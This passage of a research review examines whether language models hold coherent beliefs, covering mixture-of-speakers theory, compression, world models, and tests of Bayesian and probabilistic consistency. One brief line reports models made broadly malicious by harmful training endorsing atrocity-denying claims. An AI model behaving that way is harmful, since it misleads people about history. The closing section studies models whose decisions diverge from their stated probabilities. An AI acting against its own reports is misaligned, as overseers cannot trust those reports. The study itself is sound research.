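In words, the model weighs up who might be speaking, given the text so far, and averages what those speakers would say next.

The formula predicts that answers will usually agree within a text but often disagree across texts. Suppose half of all authors assert each of two related statements, A and B, with probability 0.95, and the other half assert each with probability 0.05. Within one text, the same author responds to both statements, so the answers match about 90% of the time. In separate texts, the model draws a new author each time, and the answers match only 50% of the time.

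Kang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about simulated people. If a researcher runs a model twice on the same short description of a person, the two runs will probably add conflicting details. "This is not a model error", they write, because many different people fit the description. They advise adding each new detail to the context before asking anything else.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the prediction on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believed a set of statements 𝒜, another believed a different set ℬ, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict them.

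The network's own articles closely matched the mix of authors, with 31% consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output fitted that type. So the network mostly kept to one type of author within an article but contradicted itself from one article to the next. Andreas argues that we have no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to hold a belief of its own about any statement.

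The experiment shows that prediction can produce this pattern. However, knowing the facts can help a model predict what an author of real text will say, and it could not help here because nothing in the toy world was true.

Real models also fall short of the ideal within a text. In an example Andreas quotes, a version of GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then that her mother had always made it for her. Kang and colleagues say that base models may lose track of a speaker over long contexts. Such lapses make predictions worse, so pretraining penalizes them.

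### After pretraining

Most people use models that have become assistants through further training, called post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training moves models away from the mixture of speakers, because developers want one recognizable voice and similar answers to the same prompt. In the formula, the speaker's personality then hardly depends on the context.

Base models in several model families predicted human replies about as well as their own output. The post-trained versions predicted their own output very well and human replies much less well, which suggests that they had narrowed to a small range of voices.

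Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines the Assistant, one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate. If the same character answers in every conversation, the answers should agree more across conversations than the mixture formula implies for a base model.

But a single character can still be inconsistent. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions of this kind, and that these conflicted. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test because any contradiction could be attributed to a badly simulated character.

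### What connects separate texts

The same network predicts every text, so a model's answers in different texts are not independent, even though the training loss has no term comparing them. A change that improves one prediction can alter many others. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that models retrieve facts about a noun such as "the Eiffel Tower" as soon as it appears, before any question about it. If a travel guide and an exam paper trigger the same retrieval, the model will put the tower in Paris in both. A network may also store one account of the facts because its capacity is limited.

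Facts can carry over between very different kinds of text. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin responding in German.

The connection can also fail. In the "reversal curse", which Goldstein discusses, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space cannot answer when asked who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 had this problem much less than GPT-3, so in this case the sharing seems to improve with capability. But shared weights don't remove the incentive in the two-audience example, because a network with enough capacity can store both what is written in journals and what is written in forums,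 and lower its loss by keeping them separate.

Another objection is that a model needs accurate information to predict careful authors. Marks and colleagues use the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. A model needs to be able to multiply to continue it reliably, because a careful author will reach 9,716. The same applies to reference works and laboratory reports. This is a good reason to expect strong predictors to contain a lot of accurate and mutually consistent information, but not to expect them to use it when the likely author is careless or mistaken.

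The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against inferring how a model works from how it was trained. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about numbers. Training on prediction may likewise build a model of the world that works nothing like guessing the next word. Researchers at Anthropic found that even when Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task, it represents quantities such as the position in the line as curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation.

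This is a sound objection to the claim that next-token predictors cannot have coherent beliefs. Training rewards low loss, and many different internal mechanisms could achieve the same loss. The objection is weaker against the example of the two audiences, which concerns the model's answers. A model that minimizes the loss has to predict 0.9 in one setting and 0.2 in the other, whatever mechanism it uses.

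### Changing the speaker

If answers depend on the simulated speaker, changing the speaker should change the answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test using number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. They asked models for the next number in one context and for the rule in a separate context, then checked whether the rule produced the number.

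The answers agreed 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, 75% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers calculated that agreement would have been between 8.5% and 15% if the models had chosen at random among valid answers. Consistency barely changed when they varied the speaker that the prompt told the model to simulate, or when they separately varied the task, in one version telling the model to choose randomly between valid answers.

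This is only weak evidence against the simulation account. The speakers had no known disagreement about number sequences, so there was little reason to expect a good predictor to give them different answers. All three models had also gone through post-training. The researchers dropped the one base model they tried because it was too inaccurate.

The models also always gave their most likely answer, which hides any alternatives. Bartsch and colleagues looked at the probabilities text-davinci-003 assigned to the next number and found that it almost always ranked another valid continuation above every wrong one. Random sampling could therefore have produced more disagreement.

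Later work found larger effects on what models mention. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) varied the person asking and found that most models' answers to different kinds of people were less alike than repeated answers to the same kind. The differences were mainly in emphasis, and many models kept naming much the same people and places. *LLMpedia* (2026) varied the persona a model adopted when writing encyclopedia articles. On the paper's main topics, GPT-5-mini used almost entirely different section headings for different political personas, while Llama-3.3-70B mostly reused the same ones. Answers and articles can differ in these ways without contradicting each other, so neither result measures incoherence directly.

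The most informative test used speakers whose beliefs clearly differ from modern ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They then examined falsehoods that each character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to score statements as true or false. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

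Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it adopt the character's identity 98% of the time, but raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers inserted one of these beliefs as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended the belief 14% of the time. This suggests that the characters a model plays draw on a shared store of facts, and that a role mostly changes what the model says.

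More intensive training had deeper effects. Training a model on a character's outlook and self-descriptions raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, in models that harmful training had made broadly malicious.

As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, and not only belief. Their figures give some reason to suspect this. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the lighter training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. Claims that people once widely believed may score higher because so many authors asserted them.

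## Whether compression pushes models towards one consistent picture of the world

The training loss has no term that compares separate texts, but there is an indirect argument that it produces coherence anyway. It treats prediction as a form of compression and has three steps:

1. Better prediction means a shorter description of the data. Standard coding methods can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total is the log loss in different units, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits.
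2. One shared model of the world is shorter than many separate ones. Storing a fact once takes less space than storing it again for every kind of text that mentions it.
3. Stronger predictors should therefore converge on one account of the world. Its parts will fit together, because all the texts describe the same world.

The formal version is the principle of minimum description length, which Krestnikov (2026) discusses in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The principle is to choose the model *M* that minimizes L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*), where L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to describe the data *D* using the model. Minimizing log loss directly reduces only the second term. The length of the model matters indirectly, because neural networks have limited capacity and tend to learn simple functions.

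### A record of who says what

The third step is the weakest, because authors contradict one another. The shortest description of contradictory text may be a model of the world plus a record of who says what. Krestnikov considers a set of answers, some from correct rules and some from false ones. The total description length is

L(correct rules) + L(false rules) + L(record of sources) + Σ L(answer | its source).

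Suppose half of 1,000 answers are wrong. If each wrong answer is one of 16 equally likely errors, specifying it takes 4 bits, or 2,000 bits for all 500. If the wrong answers all follow one false rule that takes 100 bits to state, those 100 bits specify all of them. Recording the source of each answer takes up to one bit per answer, but almost nothing if the style of a text reveals which rules its author uses.

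A description that left out the false rule would have to list the 500 wrong answers one by one, so the shortest description includes both sets of rules. The same holds for the medical journal and the patients' forum. Compression favours learning both positions and who holds them. It works against falsehoods only when they follow no systematic pattern.

### Training on contradictory answers

Krestnikov tested this by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11. In the other, the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

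Researchers usually score such models by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer, which inflates the result. Suppose a model has learned only that half the answers are right and that each problem has ten equally likely errors. It gives the correct answer 50% and each error 5%, so the correct answer is more likely in every comparison, even though the errors together are just as likely. Krestnikov instead calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the correct answer and all possible errors. On this measure, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

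| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats one error | Random errors: correct answer's share | False rule: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models favoured the correct answer. The smaller models' low shares partly reflect a lack of skill, since weak models spread probability over errors that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, models with 12 million or more parameters favoured the correct answer, and the share was 59.4% at 86 million.

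Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. They preferred the correct solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. When Krestnikov made 60% of the answers follow the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs.

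An ideal predictor of this training data would score exactly 50% in both versions, because half the answers are wrong. The 59% score is therefore a small departure from ideal prediction, and we have no reason to expect the gap to grow as models improve. In later tests with a newer architecture, the score against random errors stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% as models grew from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

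Two further experiments tested whether compression explains the preference. If it does, a model should give the truth more probability when the falsehoods are more complicated. Krestnikov first drew each error at random from a set of false rules. As the number of rules increased from one to ten, the correct answer's win rate against a single error rose from 47% to 90%. But its share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, so the higher win rate came from splitting the errors' probability among more alternatives.

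The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table makes the rule longer to describe. When Krestnikov counted only the error that appeared in training, the correct answer's share of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model rose from 55.6% with a 1-entry table to 71.8% with 64 entries. When he counted every error the table could produce, the share with 64 entries was 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the length of the false rule's description. The one-entry result is also puzzling, because the correct answer got more than half the probability even though the false rule was consistent.

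The result changed when the model could predict which error would appear. In one version, a digit in the problem determined the error, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The lower share might reflect less confidence in the arithmetic, so it does not show that the models came to prefer the false answers. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still got 65.1% when compared only with the error that the digit determined.

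In real text, a false claim often conflicts with many other documents, which gives the truth an advantage that the experiments leave out. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites two studies in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on other data that agreed with the reliable sources. So compression may favour the truth when a falsehood conflicts with other data. It favours the truth much less when the falsehood is isolated, or when a community of authors has worked it out consistently.

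### Similar representations in different models

If strong predictors converge on one account of the world, different models should come to resemble each other internally. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. The researchers took 1,024 images with captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models.

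Later tests weakened this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with network size even for unrelated representations. When they corrected for chance similarity, which they estimated by shuffling the image-caption pairs, the correlation between language ability and global similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the drop for global similarity could come from how the correction handles the search for the best-matching layers, so the question remains open.

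The agreement on neighbours is also coarse. In a pool of only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that enlarging the pool to 15 million cut the overlap between a vision model and a language model from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35% to 62%. Among recent language models, similarity to vision models no longer rose in line with scores on reasoning benchmarks.

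Koepke and colleagues found that six language models arranged captions within the same category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that such models may be converging on a shared statistical model of the data rather than on a single underlying reality. Two models could agree perfectly and still contain the same contradiction, for example if both assign a claim a probability of 0.9 when it appears in a journal and 0.2 when it appears on a forum.

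### One skill in several pieces

A network can also reach low loss whether it stores a piece of knowledge once or several times. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people guided the evolution of images, and the other came from ordinary training. The evolved network had acquired symmetry early and reused it, while the trained network drew the left and right sides with separate mechanisms, an arrangement the researchers call fractured.

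A model with a fractured skill can give inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn everything at once. A model that is trained on calculus before it has mastered arithmetic may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus.

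GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have developed a single method of adding or seen enough examples to cover both cases. The skull networks show that networks with identical outputs can differ greatly inside, but they are weak evidence about how large language models store what they know.

### Accurate predictions from an inconsistent map

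Models can also fail to form one consistent picture when all their data come from a single consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 on a board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

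Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same onward journeys. On a test of whether the models met this condition, a perfect map would score 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a model trained on random routes scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations.

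These inconsistencies mattered when the models had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it had assigned the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes remained valid. The random-route model still performed well at that rate, but only 51% of its routes were valid when they replaced 75% of its turns.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-route model had a much better internal map than its directions suggested. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. The model failed mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position, especially on long journeys when the destination was still far away. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised the score on the same-intersection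 test from 0.52 to 0.69.

A model can therefore hold a consistent account of the world and still give inconsistent answers, because it does not always use that account correctly. This defence does not extend to the shortest-route model, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections that reliably. That model was trained only on efficient routes and did its own task very well despite having a poor map. The most varied training routes produced the best map.

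In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated planetary systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and looked for a formula that matched its force predictions. Each sample of planetary systems gave a different and meaningless law, including one in which the force did not depend on distance.

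However, predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that, in a simplified version of the task, a transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did, when it could see many past positions, and learned Newton's account when it could see only two. Ellipses are a consistent description of orbits, so a model can have a coherent picture of them without Newton's laws.

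Language models have shown a similar gap. Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave them seating puzzles, and GPT-4 solved every one whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers also tested whether it would accept the same further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. On that test it scored only 0.21 out of 1.

### Joining facts from separate documents

The compression argument also predicts that models will combine facts they learned separately, because working out a consequence takes less space than storing it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models sometimes do this. The study trained models on examples that only implied a fact, much as distances to known cities can reveal the identity of an unnamed one. The models could then state the fact without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

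The reversal curse shows how narrow this ability can be. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified model trained only on facts in one direction, and proves that the correct answer scores no higher than any alternative when the question runs in the other direction. Training a model to predict each name from the other removes the problem, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that the model then stores one fact. It seems to store each direction separately, so correct answers in both directions do not show that the knowledge is unified.

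Models also have trouble chaining facts together. Suppose a model has learned that Ann's closest friend is Ben and that Ben was born in 1950. If it cannot give the birth year of Ann's closest friend, it has a gap in its beliefs, but if it answers 1962, it has contradicted itself.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could combine facts about invented people. Models failed to do so even when they answered questions about single facts with 97% accuracy. Adding examples of combined facts to pretraining helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but none of the nine formats the researchers tried helped with questions about anyone else.

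The training objective may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a transformer that runs text through the same layers twice and carries the linking fact from the first pass to the second. When they trained it to predict only the final answers, two of its three variants answered almost perfectly, even on questions whose linking person or thing had not appeared in any combined question during training. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do with language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

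Large models have the same weakness. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. The models were right only 37% to 64% of the time when they had to combine two facts they knew, and 12% or less when they had to combine four or more. When the prompt supplied the facts, accuracy was at least 94% for questions that combined up to three. In a related test on artificial networks of connections, 12 other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, also did much worse once a question required more than one step. Size alone has therefore not solved the problem.

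## Probability judgments and decisions compared across models

The way a network stores related facts affects users only through its answers, so several research groups have measured how far those answers conflict. They put logically related questions to a range of finished models, asking each question in a separate call so that no answer could influence another. More capable models usually contradict themselves less, but the models also differ in their training data and post-training, and some of the exceptions are large.

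### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a credence. In its simplest form, the new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger pretrained models follow this rule more closely.

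In one item, a speaker names a favourite author, Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." Separate copies of the model give the probability of each name before the remark, of the remark after each name, and of each name after the remark. If a model starts with odds of 1 to 2 for Austen over Shakespeare and gives the remark four times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the odds should rise to 2 to 1. The expected update in log odds is therefore ln 4, or 1.39. If the odds rise only to 1 to 1, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69.

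The researchers' measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons. The table shows a small and a large model from each family. The slope, which should be 1, is the observed update per unit of expected update.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
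| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except that it was lower for the largest GPT-2 model than for the second largest. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and hard mathematics problems. The trend on the other two, which test instruction-following and multistep reasoning about stories, was too weak to distinguish from chance.

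Size explains only part of the difference in scores. Llama 3 with 1.24 billion parameters scored almost as high as a Pythia model ten times larger, so better data or training can make up for smaller size. But the smallest Falcon 3 model scored the same as a GPT-2 model of similar size that is five years older. The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they share their training data, and among them the coefficient rose clearly with size. It did not rise significantly during training, although Imran and colleagues could check this for only four models.

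A model can also have a high correlation and still be seriously incoherent. If it always moved its log-odds 40% as far as it should, it would have a perfect coefficient of 1. But if it started at even odds and received evidence that favoured one hypothesis 8 to 1, its credence would rise to 0.70 instead of 0.89. The slopes in the table suggest that the tested models do move too little, though noise in the expected updates would also flatten the slopes. Imran and colleagues preferred a correlation to a measure of error size because a model that gave every token the same probability would have no errors, since its expected and actual updates would all be zero.

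Even a perfect predictor of text might score below 1 on this test, because the expected update depends on texts in which the speaker names an author and then makes the remark, while the observed update depends on texts in the reverse order. If admirers of Austen tend to explain their tastes before naming her, and admirers of Shakespeare tend to explain theirs after naming him, the two orders have different probabilities and the updates should not match. The study is therefore good evidence that, among pretrained models with up to about 15 billion parameters, larger ones track evidence better. It is weaker evidence about the models' beliefs, and it did not cover assistants.

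### A direct answer against the sum over hidden cases

Potash tested seven current assistants on the law of total probability. Each item gives the model a few records from which it must infer a hidden fact. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees each source's track record. One call asks how likely the plant is to close. Four more ask how likely one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely the closure would be in each case.

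The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the Gazette is careful and 0.742 that it is careless, with a 0.114 chance of closure in the first case and 0.374 in the second. Together they give

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

which is also the correct direct answer. Potash measures the gap between a model's direct answer and its own sum in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that got all four parts right but answered 0.40 directly would have a gap of about 0.41.

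| Model | Mean gap (95% interval) | Gap in percentage points | Persistent part (95% interval) | Mean error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
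| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models were each better than Gemini, GLM and Haiku by more than chance would explain, but their differences from each other and from DeepSeek could be due to chance. The two Claude models are the closest to a controlled comparison, since one company made both and Haiku is the small, fast version. Haiku's mean gap was three times the other Claude model's. The other comparisons mix differences in capability with differences between companies. The models also ran at different reasoning-effort settings: Grok at low, DeepSeek and GLM at high, and the rest at medium.

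A separate group of items illustrates contradiction clearly. In one, the models received a table of 300 batteries and had to estimate how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from.

| | Kept capacity after slow charging | Kept capacity after fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older line (162 batteries) | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
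| Newer line (138 batteries) | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |
| Both lines | 132 of 196 | 39 of 104 |

The correct calculation weights each line's success rate by its share of all the batteries: 0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57 = 0.605. DeepSeek gave the correct value for every part of this sum when asked separately, but when asked directly for the result, it answered 0.6735, which is 132/196. That figure is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375 when its own figures implied 0.275. Both models seem to have given the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged that way, which answers a slightly different question. Every other answer in this group matched the model's own sum almost exactly.

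### Which contradictions persist

The persistent part in the table is what remains after Potash's correction for noise. It is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the mean gap. Both figures matter. Half of DeepSeek's gaps, for example, were 0.013 or smaller, but the model was consistently wrong on a few items. Of the variance in its gaps, 44% was persistent, the largest share of any model.

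GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent contradictions were small, but they were detectable because its answers varied little with the wording. The estimate for Opus was zero, but its interval extended to 0.14, so Opus may have as much persistent incoherence as GPT-6.1 Sol, or more. These estimates rest on only 83 comparisons from 57 items.

For most models, the persistent contradictions had little consistent direction. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 above its sums and Gemini's averaged 0.11 below, but most of the contradiction varied from item to item, so a fixed correction to a model's answers would remove little of it.

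The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of item. When the records about sources or machine faults included every probability as a number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. When words such as "usually" replaced the numbers, six of the seven models still had average gaps of 0.11 or less on fault diagnosis. The largest gaps came from claims with several parts, for example that a certain publisher is based in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that this author writes about the Cold War. The models had to judge the whole claim from reports on its parts by sources of varying reliability. When words replaced the numbers, the average gap on these items ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

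Some of that gap may come from a model reading "usually" as 80% in one call and 70% in another. But Haiku still had an average gap of 0.38 on multi-part claims that stated every number, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On a test made up only of the easy calculations, all seven models would have scored as nearly coherent. By contrast, Filbry and colleagues used real forecasting questions about politics, technology and other events, and found violations in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. A model's coherence score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which questions the researchers chose.

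### Contradiction and accuracy

Within every model Potash tested, items with larger gaps also had larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. In the five models with at least 16 gaps above 0.5, direct answers on those items had 2.6 to 4.8 times the error of direct answers on items with gaps of 0.1 or less.

Some of the link between incoherence and error follows from arithmetic, since any contradiction guarantees some error. Difficult items also tend to increase both coherence gaps and errors. The seven models ranked in roughly the same order by coherence as by accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. GLM was an exception, with more accurate direct answers than Grok but a larger average gap.

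Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 related questions for each of 100 cases. Incoherence, measured as the profit an imaginary bettor could guarantee by betting against the model, varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models strongly tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

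Part of this agreement is also mechanical. By the theorem on proper scoring rules, a model as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2 could lower its average squared error by at least 0.003 just by making its answers coherent, which is about a sixth of the difference between the most and least accurate models. Next-day returns are hard for any model to predict, so differences in skill have little effect on the accuracy scores.

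The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It beat much newer and generally stronger systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the newer models may have done less reasoning on the questions. Even so, general capability did not determine coherence on this task.

Greater coherence does not always bring greater accuracy. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates. Others looked like a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' underlying assumptions about the world were wrong.

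A model can reach the correct probability through an incoherent update. Suppose it gives a claim even odds, then reads two news reports and treats each as four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If it assumes the reports are independent, Bayes' rule takes the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second report copied the first, the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A model that moved its log-odds only half as far as its own assumptions required would arrive at 80%.

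Whether breaking a question down gives a better answer than asking it directly also depends on the task and the model. Like Potash's study, *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) tested the law of total probability. It found that adding up a model's estimates for small subgroups was more accurate than asking about the whole population. But in Potash's study, the sum over hidden cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model.

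### Different ways to read a credence

Imran and colleagues took credences from the probabilities a model gives to words, while Potash had models write out their probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026) showed in *Beyond Calibration* how much this choice can matter. In each of 480 pairs of questions, they asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, in a separate call, whether it did not apply.

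When credence was measured as the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the sum of its credences in a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293. When the model wrote down a probability, the average difference was 0.122. Under the first method, the model also rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The model was the same each time, so a difference of this kind between two studies could come entirely from the method.

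Li and colleagues ran the same questions on Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its average miss was 0.064, about half that of Qwen's written answers. TypeSafe trains Jev for calibrated decisions, meaning that events it rates 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. That training may explain Jev's smaller average miss better than general ability does. Jev's contradictions were still about five times as large as its random variation would explain, and the probabilities it gave to three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average.

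### From stated beliefs to decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) on four medical tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

The main test checks whether a model's stated probability contains all the information the model uses to judge who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill, and 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The model's decisions then reflect information about the patients that its stated probabilities leave out.

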